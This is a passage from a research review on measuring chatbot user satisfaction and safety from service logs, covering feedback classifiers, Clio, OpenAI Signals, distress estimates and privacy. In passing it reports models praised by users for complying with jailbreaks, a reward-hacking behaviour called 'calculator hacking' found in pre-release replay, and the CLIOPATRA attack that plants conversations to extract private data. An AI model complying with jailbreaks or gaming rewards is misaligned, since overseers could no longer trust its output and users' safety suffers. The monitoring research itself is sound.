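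Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 74 LMSYS conversations and 34 WildChat conversations, using the five categories above plus "no feedback". Two researchers independently labelled about half the conversations. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.74 for positive, negative or no feedback and 0.60 for all six labels, so trained readers can apply the taxonomy fairly consistently.

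In WildChat, 165 of 179 follow-up messages (92%) contained feedback, as did 106 of 148 (72%) in LMSYS. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare. The LMSYS figure is probably too high for ordinary use, because earlier researchers had selected those conversations for containing feedback. Negative feedback also doesn't necessarily mean that the user was unhappy. "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" counts as negative because the first plot lacked a label, but the person who wrote it may have been quite pleased with the plot.

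Finding feedback automatically was much harder than finding it by hand. Liu and colleagues gave whole conversations to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with instructions and examples. It found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. On short extracts whose last message was always feedback, it found 69%. Newer models would presumably improve on these numbers. Still, testing a detector on hand-picked extracts may badly overestimate how well it works on a full log.

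Positive feedback can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 user requests that led to positive feedback with 1,000 random ones in each collection. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average. When the researchers read some of them, they found users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused. Many of those in LMSYS were "jailbreaks", attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, in which the user encourages the model as it complies. In WildChat, however, the requests that led to praise had the highest average quality, so the praise there may often have been deserved. An operator could check this by reading a sample of the praised conversations. Refusals made up less than 3% of replies in every group, so they can't explain much of the negative feedback.

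Both collections also contain many conversations with no user reaction. Zhang and colleagues extracted the conversations about programming and split them wherever the user changed the subject. Of the resulting 66,371 conversations, 46,864 (71%) had only one user message, so methods that depend on the user's next message can't be applied to them.

Zhang and colleagues then studied a sample of 378 longer programming conversations. Satisfaction was lower when users wanted to improve existing code than when they wanted to look up information or design algorithms. It also declined as conversations got longer and users spent more of their messages correcting errors. Some of that decline may be a selection effect, because people whose code works early tend to stop writing, which leaves a larger share of people with hard problems in the later turns.

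### Sentiment in Google's coding assistant

*Reading Between the Lines* applies a simpler method to the service log of Google's internal coding assistant. The researchers randomly selected 372 regular users and collected nine weeks of their conversations from spring 2025, about 6,300 conversations and 36,000 turns. They assumed that the tone of a user's message reflects the user's opinion of the reply before it.

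A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rated each message on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. At first it often rated pasted error messages as negative because they contain many words like "failed". The researchers added a step to separate what the user had written from what they had pasted, and then scored only the user's own text.

The method can't score the first message of a conversation, because no reply comes before it. It was able to score 83% of turns, and 67% of conversations had at least one message that could be scored. Of all turns, about 75% were neutral, 7% negative and 1% positive. The method therefore found a clear opinion in only about 8% of turns, but that is roughly 13 times the 0.6% that had a thumbs rating.

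One of the researchers' two checks compared the scores with users' thumb ratings. In 32 turns, the user had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down and the model had also detected positive or negative sentiment. The two were significantly associated, and the test statistic corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. This is encouraging, but the estimate is imprecise because there were so few turns.

For the second check, two of the researchers hand-labelled a sample of 50 messages from each category. They agreed well with each other (kappa 0.72). The automatic label matched their final label for 75% of messages overall (85% for negative messages, 75% for neutral and 69% for positive).

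The 75% for neutral messages matters more than its equal weight in the sample suggests, because the log is overwhelmingly neutral. If it means that a quarter of the messages labelled "neutral" expressed an opinion, the method missed opinions in about 19% of all turns, more than twice as many as it found. The negative labels would then be fairly reliable, but their total would be a serious undercount.

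Sentiment was also weakly related to whether people kept using the assistant. The correlation between a user's average sentiment in the first four weeks and whether they returned in the next four was 0.15, so sentiment accounted for about 2% of the variation in who returned.

Conversations with negative sentiment averaged about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive and 4 for neutral ones. A long conversation is therefore a plausible warning sign for a coding assistant, though not for every chatbot. Liu and colleagues cite research on social chatbots that treated long user messages as a sign of satisfaction, which is reasonable when the aim is an enjoyable chat.

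### The quality measure for ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by economists and OpenAI researchers, is the largest study of this kind. It used language models to classify more than a million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025, so that no human had to read them. One classifier used what the user wrote after a reply to label the exchange as good, bad or unknown (Solveo, *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*).

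Good exchanges became more common over the period. By mid-2025 they outnumbered bad ones by more than four to one, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview* (2025). The ratio was about seven to one for self-expression, which includes talking about relationships and playing games, and about two to one for technical help and for multimedia, which includes making images. The overall ratio rose even though multimedia requests jumped in 2025, after OpenAI released new image tools. Because multimedia had a poor ratio, an easier mix of requests is a less likely explanation for the improvement.

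These ratios are hard to compare across products. In Google's coding assistant, negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one, almost the reverse of the ChatGPT result. Google's engineers may still have been satisfied with most replies. The odds formula for thumbs applies here too, with "expresses an opinion in the next message" in place of "clicks". If 80% of the replies were satisfactory, the ratio would mean that dissatisfied engineers were 28 times as likely to show it as satisfied ones. This is plausible, because engineers have to report broken code to get it fixed but have little reason to comment on code that works. The two classifiers also looked for different things, since Google's scored tone and ChatGPT's looked for signs of satisfaction.

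This problem also affects comparisons between topics, as with thumbs ratings. Some of the gap between seven to one and two to one may arise simply because people write more warmly about personal matters.

The agreement between a classifier and users' direct feedback that National Review quotes comes from this paper and suggests that the measure works for large groups of messages. The evidence for individual conversations is much worse. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post about the paper's methods, reports that the researchers tested their classifiers on 149 WildChat conversations that people had also labelled. The human labellers' kappa was 0.46 for the topic of a conversation and only 0.13 for its quality.

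A kappa of 0.13 means agreement was barely better than chance. Kappa can be misleadingly low when one label dominates, as in the psychiatric example earlier, and "unknown" may well dominate here. Even so, it is hard to call a classifier accurate when people can't agree on the right answers. Chatterji and colleagues seem to accept this. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025) quotes their explanation, "the inherent difficulty of inferring the user's latent satisfaction from text alone".

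Low agreement affects the ratio's trend less than its level. If the classifier makes the same kinds of mistake every month, a rising ratio still suggests that something improved. That assumption would fail if users changed how they write to ChatGPT, for example by thanking it less as the novelty wore off or chatting more casually as they got used to it.

### Learning what satisfied users sound like

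General instructions such as "decide whether the user is satisfied" leave the criteria up to the language model. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method for learning the criteria from examples, called Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics (SPUR). Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, and they designed SPUR for both general chatbots such as Bing Copilot and customer service bots.

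SPUR needs a modest number of conversations for which the user's satisfaction is already known. A language model reads these and lists what in each user's messages suggests satisfaction or dissatisfaction. It then condenses the lists into a short rubric, with entries such as "the user thanks the chatbot" or "the user repeats the question". It scores new conversations against each entry and adds up the scores.

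SPUR resembles PARADISE, except that a language model, not a person, selects which features of a conversation to count. The analyst can read the rubric and see which entries lowered a score, which isn't possible with a model that outputs only a number. But the rubric depends on the labelled examples. If the labels come from thumbs ratings, SPUR will learn how people who click thumbs express themselves, and it may miss signs of dissatisfaction in people who never click.

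Some researchers have since trained chatbots on the reactions that such methods detect. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite several examples, including *WildFeedback* (2026), whose team overlaps with SPUR's. Other researchers have extended the idea by looking beyond the text.

Gooding and Grefenstette, of Google DeepMind, used the second approach. They had about 2,100 conversations from paid participants, who each described their goal and afterwards rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale. One conversation shows why text alone can mislead. The participant wanted to chat about a television programme, but the chatbot named the wrong episode, responded slowly and apologised repeatedly. The participant changed the subject, then left with "Thanks for talking to me". A classifier that read only this last message would probably call the conversation a success.

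The TRACE method turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for messages with similar meanings. It uses the embeddings and timestamps to compute measures such as how much the chatbot repeats itself, how far the conversation drifts from the goal and how long each turn takes. A statistical model then predicts satisfaction from these measures, without using the text of the messages. Repetition by the chatbot and a larger number of turns were both associated with lower satisfaction.

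To test it, Gooding and Grefenstette took pairs of conversations with different ratings and asked which one the user had preferred. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Language model that reads the transcript | 70.0% |
| TRACE alone | 68.2% |
| Both combined | 80.2% |

The language model and TRACE gave different answers for 38.7% of the pairs, so each picked up things the other missed. TRACE did better on creative tasks and brainstorming (74.4% against 67.5%). The language model did better on accessibility support (75.1% against 70.6%), where users tend to say more explicitly whether they are satisfied.

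Part of the gain from combining them may arise simply because the statistical model had learned from other participants' ratings, while the researchers had only adjusted the language model's instructions. Some of TRACE's measures also need a statement of the user's goal, which real service logs seldom contain. An operator could ask a language model to guess the goal from the first message, but the guess would be wrong for people like the cake baker, who work out what they want as they go.

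### Does feedback in conversations identify real faults?

A good test of implicit feedback is whether a chatbot can use it to give better answers. If users' complaints identify real faults, a reply written with access to the complaint should be better than one written without it. Liu and colleagues tested this and got mixed results, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute to the grading method.

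Liu and colleagues took messages where users had criticised the chatbot's reply and had GPT-4o-mini write two new replies to each. One was based on the original message alone, and the other also on the old reply and the user's criticism. On LMSYS, a preference model comparing the two preferred the reply that used the criticism in only 19% of cases when given just the original message, and in 48% when also given the criticism.

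They also trained two small language models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 of these new replies at a time. They tested the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly simple questions with one follow-up each, and on 500 longer, more complicated questions from real users, taken from WildBench. GPT-4 graded the answers. Each table cell gives the score after training on replies written without the criticism, then the score after training on replies written with it.

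| Source of conversations | Model | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Vicuna-7B | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| LMSYS | Mistral-7B | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| WildChat | Vicuna-7B | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| WildChat | Mistral-7B | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Using the content of the criticism improved results on the simple questions in three cases out of four and worsened them on the complicated ones every time. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench questions already state clearly what the user wants, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow the instructions less closely.

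In all of these comparisons, however, another model did the grading. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether such graders notice when a reply has been corrected. They first planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics. For example, they changed a database command so that it deleted every user account instead of only the inactive ones. Two language models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve each faulty answer, with or without a simulated user's explanation of how to fix it. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,000 pieces of real feedback from public conversations.

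A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, evaluated the new replies in two separate tasks. In the first, it was given the feedback and judged whether each reply had addressed it. In the second, it was given only the user's original question and the two replies, and chose the better one or declared a tie. The decisive cases are those where, in the first task, it judged that only the reply written with feedback had fixed the problem.

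| Data | Model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Decisive cases in which the grader chose the fixed reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% of 205 |
| Planted errors | Small | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% of 574 |
| Real feedback | Large | 70% | 89% | 34% of 215 |
| Real feedback | Small | 26% | 53% | 54% of 274 |

Feedback helped in every row, but the grader chose the reply that had fixed the problem in 34% of cases. In the other 66%, it either rated the two replies equal or chose the worse one, so an operator relying on this grader would usually conclude that the feedback had made no difference or had done harm.

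Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the grader tends to miss the same errors as the model that writes the replies, so a model that can't find an error by itself also can't recognise the correction. They tested this by having Gemini 3 Flash grade the small model's replies. It chose the fixed reply in 87.7% of cases where it had been able to fix the error without help, and in 72.2% where it had needed feedback. Style seems to matter too. The grader chose an original answer over a copy with a planted error at least 96.6% of the time. It had trouble mainly when the two replies differed in many other ways, such as tone and formatting, that could outweigh one wrong detail.

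The results for planted errors are strong because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. When they checked a sample of the first job's verdicts by hand, their judgments agreed with the verdicts at a kappa of 0.81. The simulated users were unrealistically helpful, though, because the model that planted each error also wrote the explanation of it. When the simulated users said only that something was wrong, the gain shrank to 3.4 percentage points for the large model and about 10 for the small one.

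The results are much weaker for real feedback, where the same check gave a kappa of only 0.24 on 63 examples. Most verdicts for the large model were "fixed", which can push kappa down, so 0.24 doesn't prove that the verdicts were mostly wrong. But both the rise from 70% to 89% and the choice of decisive cases depend on those verdicts. If many of those cases weren't decisive, the grader is less at fault than the 34% suggests.

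The comparison is also partly circular, because the first job is to judge whether a reply did what the feedback requested, and only one of the two replies came from a model given that request. If someone complains that a recipe isn't vegan, that model will produce a vegan recipe and the other probably won't. A grader given only the original question has no reason to prefer the vegan one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried to filter out such cases, but in the sample they checked, about 7% of the filter's decisions were wrong and the checker couldn't judge another 7%.

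Their explanation fits the preference model's judgments in Liu and colleagues' study, which were much less favorable when the model wasn't given the criticism. Whether it also explains the training results is less clear. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to apply to training but didn't train any models, and a bias in GPT-4's grading would have to be very large to account for Mistral's drop from 51.7 to 31.8 on WildBench. The suggestion that the trained models had stopped following instructions closely is at least as plausible.

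Operators can use complaints for monitoring without settling the question about training. Even when the errors were planted, the large model left about 14% of them unfixed if nobody told it what was wrong, and a stronger model from the same family often failed to choose the corrected version. A complaint can therefore lead a human reader to a fault that an automated check would miss. *Reading Between the Lines* recommends using sentiment in roughly this way, to find conversations worth reading, and warns against treating it as a complete measure of satisfaction.

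## Automated grading of whole conversations at scale

People can read the complaints about an assistant that a few hundred engineers use, but hundreds of millions of users produce far too much to read, and most of them wouldn't want strangers reading their messages. Operators of general-purpose chatbots therefore have language models read the service log and show staff only the totals. Typically they draw a random sample, remove names and other identifiers, have an automated grader label each message or conversation, and report a category only if enough people fall into it. Some operators use a fixed list of labels, while others group similar conversations and then name the groups.

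### Clio, step by step

Anthropic's Clio groups similar conversations and then names each group. For example, it might group a user's request for help with a letter disputing a hospital bill with other requests about billing disputes. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) presented the system as a way to find uses and misuses of Claude that nobody had thought to look for.

1. A small, cheap model reads the conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions are to omit anything private, so the answer might be "the user wants a letter disputing a medical bill". Each such attribute is called a facet. Ordinary software computes the simple ones, such as the number of turns.
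2. Another model turns that answer into an embedding, and an algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into a preset number of clusters, so that conversations with similar requests end up together.
3. Clio discards clusters that have too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, perhaps "Help people dispute bills and charges".
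5. A further model checks the descriptions on a privacy scale from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody) and removes clusters that reveal private information.
6. A model arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, which analysts browse as a map or a tree.

Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices, nearly all of it for the first step. Cost is therefore a minor obstacle to processing every conversation, and accuracy and privacy are harder problems.

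Tamkin and colleagues checked 200 summaries by hand and judged 96% of them accurate. Most errors came from long conversations in which the summary left out one of several requests. About 3% of conversations didn't clearly belong in their cluster. They also generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known subjects, and Clio recovered the right subject for 94% of them. On a second artificial set about harmful subjects, it recovered the right subject for 84%. To test privacy, they had a model look for identifying details at each stage. It found them in about 10% of 5,000 raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

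Clio did well in these tests at identifying what people talk about. The tests didn't cover whether it can judge how well a conversation went, which is harder.

Anthropic also uses Clio for safety work, where it drops the minimum cluster sizes and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts. In one such project, a model rated how concerning each conversation was, and Tamkin and colleagues compared its ratings with the flags from Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. The two correlated at 0.71 across clusters. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and had flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. An operator could look for drops in quality in the same way, by examining the clusters where users' ratings and an automated grader's ratings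 disagree most.

### Anthropic Insights, the successor to Clio

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each wrote their own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The groups received cluster descriptions and totals but did not see any of the conversations.

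Two early findings concern user satisfaction. The Stanford group found that friction between users and Claude was common but often productive, because it led people to clarify what they wanted. An operator that counted every correction as a failure would miss this. The Oxford group found that users seemed satisfied when Claude simply helped and tended to push back when it refused or disagreed. But Claude judged both its own behaviour and the user's feelings from the same transcripts, so some of that association may come from how Claude grades.

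The pilot also showed that results depend heavily on how a question is worded. The outside researchers could not check Claude's answers against private conversations, so they tested their questions on WildChat, the public collection described earlier. Some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. Anthropic withheld one whole set of Oxford's results because it strongly suspected that the prompt was badly phrased.

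Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) lists several of these problems. A grader told to name a fault in every conversation will find one, however small, unless it can answer "nothing notable". Cluster descriptions tend to be uncharitable, and may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. About 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics, but each goes into only one cluster. The accuracy figures from 2024 apply only to topics, because that study did not validate the system's judgements of Claude's behaviour or users' emotions.

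Anthropic therefore advises against using clusters to measure how common a harm is. It recommends counting with fixed categories and using clusters to learn what each category contains. That seems right, and it means an operator who discovers a new kind of failure through clustering still needs a second study to find out how often it happens.

### What OpenAI Signals counts

OpenAI uses fixed categories for Signals, a set of public statistics on ChatGPT use that it launched in February 2026 and updates regularly. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on 26 October, covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026. It reports their topics, whether they concern work, and whether the user is asking for information, requesting a piece of work or expressing a feeling. It also breaks down use by region, self-reported age and whether the user's first name is typically masculine or feminine.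 *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that practical advice is now the largest topic, at 28.1%, and that help with coding has fallen to 4.6%.

OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* describes how OpenAI produced its first data release. Each month OpenAI drew 100,000 messages at random, and a small model, GPT-5 mini, labelled each one using up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation as context, with each message cut to 5,000 characters. No researcher read these messages. OpenAI checked the model's labels against human judgements on WildChat, whose conversations researchers are allowed to read.

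Signals reports somewhat different shares from the ChatGPT study by Chatterji and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, because the two sample differently. Chatterji and colleagues first sampled conversations and then took one message from each. Signals samples messages directly, so a conversation of fifty messages counts for far more than one with a single question.

Signals leaves out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, so some of the fall in coding may reflect programmers moving to Codex rather than leaving OpenAI. The first release also excluded people who had opted out of model training, users under 18, deleted conversations, and accounts that OpenAI had banned or users had closed. These gaps could hide failures, because someone upset by a conversation may well delete it or close their account. According to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert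 parents* (Chakarian, 2026), OpenAI published a separate first report on teenagers in October 2026.

More importantly for monitoring, none of the series measures whether the replies were good. They don't include the classification of exchanges as good, bad or unknown that Chatterji and colleagues used. Signals can still show whether a change in topics might explain a rise in satisfaction.

### Correcting for an imperfect grader

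Common categories are easy to count. If a grader mislabels 2% of messages, those errors can shift an estimate that 28% of messages ask for practical advice by at most two percentage points. For something that happens in one conversation in a thousand, the same error rate makes the raw count almost useless, because false positives can far outnumber real cases.

Two numbers describe a grader's errors. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of other conversations that it correctly leaves alone. The false-negative rate is 1 minus sensitivity. Suppose that 0.1% of conversations show a user in crisis, and that the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%. In a million conversations it would give these results:

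| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User in crisis | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| User not in crisis | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,895 | 994,105 | 1,000,000 |

The grader flags about 0.59% of conversations, nearly six times the true rate, and only 15% of its flags are correct. This share, called precision, is low because there are so many ordinary conversations that wrongly flagging even 0.5% of them produces more flags than there are real cases.

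If the operator knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards. The flagged rate is the sum of the true cases caught and the false alarms:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.005895 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.000895 / 0.895 = 0.1%, as expected.

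A small error in the figure for specificity can badly distort the corrected rate. If the operator believes specificity is 99.5% when it is really 99.4%, the grader would flag 0.69% of conversations and the formula would give a rate of 0.21%, double the true one. If specificity were really 99.6%, the formula would give a negative number. Estimating specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point takes roughly 20,000 hand-checked ordinary conversations, a hundred times as many as Tamkin and colleagues used to check Clio's summaries.

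Reading a sample of the flagged conversations takes less work. From 500 of them, the operator could estimate precision at 15%, give or take about three points, and so estimate fairly accurately how many real cases the grader had caught. Missed cases are much harder to count because they make up only about one in 10,000 unflagged conversations. Human reviewers also have to read six or seven flagged conversations for each real case. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who could not keep up.

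False alarms also make changes in the true rate harder to detect. If the true rate in this example doubled to 0.2%, the flagged rate would rise only from 0.59% to 0.68%. An operator watching a chart of flags might dismiss that as noise. The severe conversations in the disempowerment study were about as rare as the cases in the table, so the same caution applies to them.

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

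The best-known estimates of this kind are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of the warning signs, had outside mental health experts review them, and estimated how much of its traffic matched them.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
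| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two columns don't always measure the same thing. For suicide, the figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some people appear in more than one row.

OpenAI called these its best current estimates and warned that they might "change materially" as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour changed. It explained in a footnote that catching a useful share of unsafe conversations means accepting some false alarms, and compared this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. But the post doesn't give the system's sensitivity or specificity, or indicate whether OpenAI subtracted false alarms from its estimates.

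A grader with a specificity of 99.5% would flag 0.5% of users even if none of them were ill, which is about seven times OpenAI's figure of 0.07% for psychosis and mania. So OpenAI must have used a far more specific system or removed most of the false alarms afterwards. If 0.07% is the raw share of users flagged, specificity must be at least 99.93%, and even at 99.965%, half of the flagged users would be false alarms. The figure could also be too low, because a system strict enough to flag so few users may miss many who hint at their distress without stating it.

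Estimates per user are more sensitive to false alarms than estimates per message, since each message is another chance for one. If a grader wrongly flags one ordinary message in 10,000, someone who sends 100 ordinary messages in a week has about a 1% chance of being flagged. Heavy users would then seem to be in distress more often than light users even if they weren't.

OpenAI also estimated that its October update cut the rate of replies that fell short of its standards by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Using the same grader before and after a change avoids some of these problems, because a constant error partly cancels out. But the standard itself is uncertain, since clinicians who judged whether replies were desirable agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. If they had approved of about half the replies, chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement, and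 the chance-corrected figure would be 0.42 to 0.54.

Information for Practice's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI’s mental health threat* (2026), which reposts the opening of an article from the medical news site STAT, was still using the October 2025 percentages the following spring. It applies them to about 800 million weekly users and concludes that hundreds of thousands of people in serious distress talk to a chatbot. It acknowledges that the figures may be imprecise, but the conclusion would hold even if they were off by a fairly large amount.

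OpenAI's later publications on the subject deal mainly with how its models respond. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (OpenAI, September 2026) presents a benchmark of realistic mental health conversations and puts ChatGPT's audience at more than a billion people a week. The benchmark doesn't measure how often such conversations happen. Multiplying the earlier percentages by the new audience would give about 1.5 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning or intent, but this assumes that only the audience's size had changed, and OpenAI had warned that its later measurements might not be comparable.

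### Replaying conversations before release

Operators can also use the service log to predict how a new model will behave before its release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The company's researchers take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automated grader searches the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour and counts the familiar ones. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real traffic to check the forecasts.

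They tested this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They compared replay with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13.

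However, a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model, did better than the difficult prompts and was about as accurate overall as replay. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds, but not on average. It had a clearer advantage where the rates had changed substantially (8 of 11), which are the cases an operator most needs to know about.

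In one forecast, Williams and colleagues expected "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking first seen in GPT-5.1, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, such as tools that behaved differently. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the service, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. If so, better engineering of the simulation could remove much of the forecasting error.

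A good match between forecast and result doesn't prove that either was correct, because the same grader produced both. Even a specificity of 99.99% would add ten false alarms per 100,000 replies to each, which matters at rates this low. The grader was also a GPT-5 model judging other GPT-5 models, and the experiments with corrected replies suggested that graders may overlook the same mistakes as the models they grade.

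Replay also cannot measure user satisfaction directly, because the user in the log was reacting to the old reply and no user has read the new one. With no thumbs-up, complaint or return visit to count, an operator can learn only what a grader thinks of the new reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but this did not noticeably improve their forecasts of misbehaviour. Using simulated users to forecast real users' satisfaction is a separate problem and probably harder.

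Outsiders can use the method with public conversations. When the researchers replayed conversations from WildChat instead of private ones, the forecasts were less accurate but still informative.

### What privacy costs the analyst

Each of these projects protects users partly by leaving some of them out.

| Project | Data | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Insights pilot | About 250,000 conversations per study | Team, Enterprise and API customers; for coding sessions, users who had not agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models |
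| Signals, first release | 100,000 messages a month | Business accounts, users who opted out of training, under-18s, deleted conversations, banned or closed accounts |
| OpenAI's replay study | About 1.3 million conversations | Enterprise, API and Codex traffic, users who opted out, temporary chats, conversations with attachments |

The bias resembles the one in ratings, but here people select themselves through their privacy settings. Someone with an embarrassing medical question seems more likely than average to use a temporary chat, and someone who wants a test result explained may attach the document. The replay study would miss both. Businesses are missing from all three, so these methods reveal little about how well a chatbot performs in a company's customer service or in a hospital.

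Field reports in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* that Anthropic's extension of storage to five years applies only to users who don't opt out of training. This difference in retention periods biases comparisons of graded conversations over time, as it does comparisons of ratings.

The grader also usually works without the user's history. In May 2026, OpenAI described risks that become clear only over time, with signs spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations. A user who asks about sleeping pills one day and about giving away a pet the next might worry a reader who saw both requests, but a grader that processes them separately is unlikely to flag either. Anthropic Insights draws a new random sample for each study, which makes people harder to identify. But it also means that no study can follow a person to find out what came of a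 piece of advice, so this design mostly can't measure efficacy.

Setting a minimum cluster size also involves a trade-off, because a higher minimum protects privacy better but makes rare faults harder to notice. Suppose a fault affects one conversation in 10,000. A sample of 250,000 would contain about 25 examples, and with a minimum of 50 per cluster, the system would drop them or merge them with other conversations. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially after a privacy audit at Imperial College London. The auditors identified no users, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

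These protections are rules of thumb, and researchers disagree about how well they work. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (*CLIOPATRA*, 2026) ran a local copy of Clio on artificial medical conversations and added conversations designed to make it reveal the contents of a particular target conversation. They recovered the medical history in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but extremely impractical on the real service, because the attacker would not know when a study was sampling conversations, and the planted ones would have to be randomly selected and get through human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that giving outside researchers access increases attackers' opportunity and motive, and that only a formal guarantee would be enough.

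The usual formal guarantee is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one record. Let M be the procedure that produces the statistics, and let x and x′ be two datasets that differ by one record. M satisfies the definition if, for every possible set of results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. OpenAI set ε at 2 in the first version of Signals, so, apart from the allowance δ, including a given message in the data could make any published result at most about 7.4 times as likely. OpenAI achieved this by adding random noise to every count.

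The noise has little effect on large categories but can distort small ones. Suppose, for illustration, that its standard deviation is 20 messages. The count for practical advice, about 28,000 of 100,000 messages, would barely change, but a problem that occurred in 50 messages might appear as 30 or 70. If OpenAI publishes more breakdowns, it has to add more noise to each count, because each message contributes to more counts. Signals therefore merges rare work activities into an "other" category, and its figures for single US states are less precise than its global ones.

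The privacy guarantee in Signals also applies to each message rather than to everything a person writes, so someone who writes to ChatGPT about the same illness every day gets weaker protection than someone who mentions it once. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) points out that protecting all of a user's messages together requires a limit on how much each user contributes. Such a limit would discard some data from the heaviest users, whose repeated visits are the best evidence of whether a chatbot is helping them.

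*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google that resembles Clio but has a formal privacy guarantee for each conversation. The system adds noise when it forms clusters and when it counts their members, and it skips clusters whose noisy count is too low. A language model then chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a list of about 200, and a second noisy count finds the most common ones. The model that writes the cluster's description receives only those keywords. An analyst could learn from the description that many people ask about medication and side effects, but probably not that the chatbot had begun to give the wrong dose of one drug.

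Outside evaluators can sometimes use the companies' totals to build better tests. Transluce, a research organisation, used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people seek mental health support to make its simulated users more realistic. It then ran more than 50,000 conversations between these simulated users and 77 versions of AI models. It could read the conversations in full because they involved no real people. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with role-play and creative writing about suicide.

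## Patient-facing medical chatbots reviewed conversation by conversation

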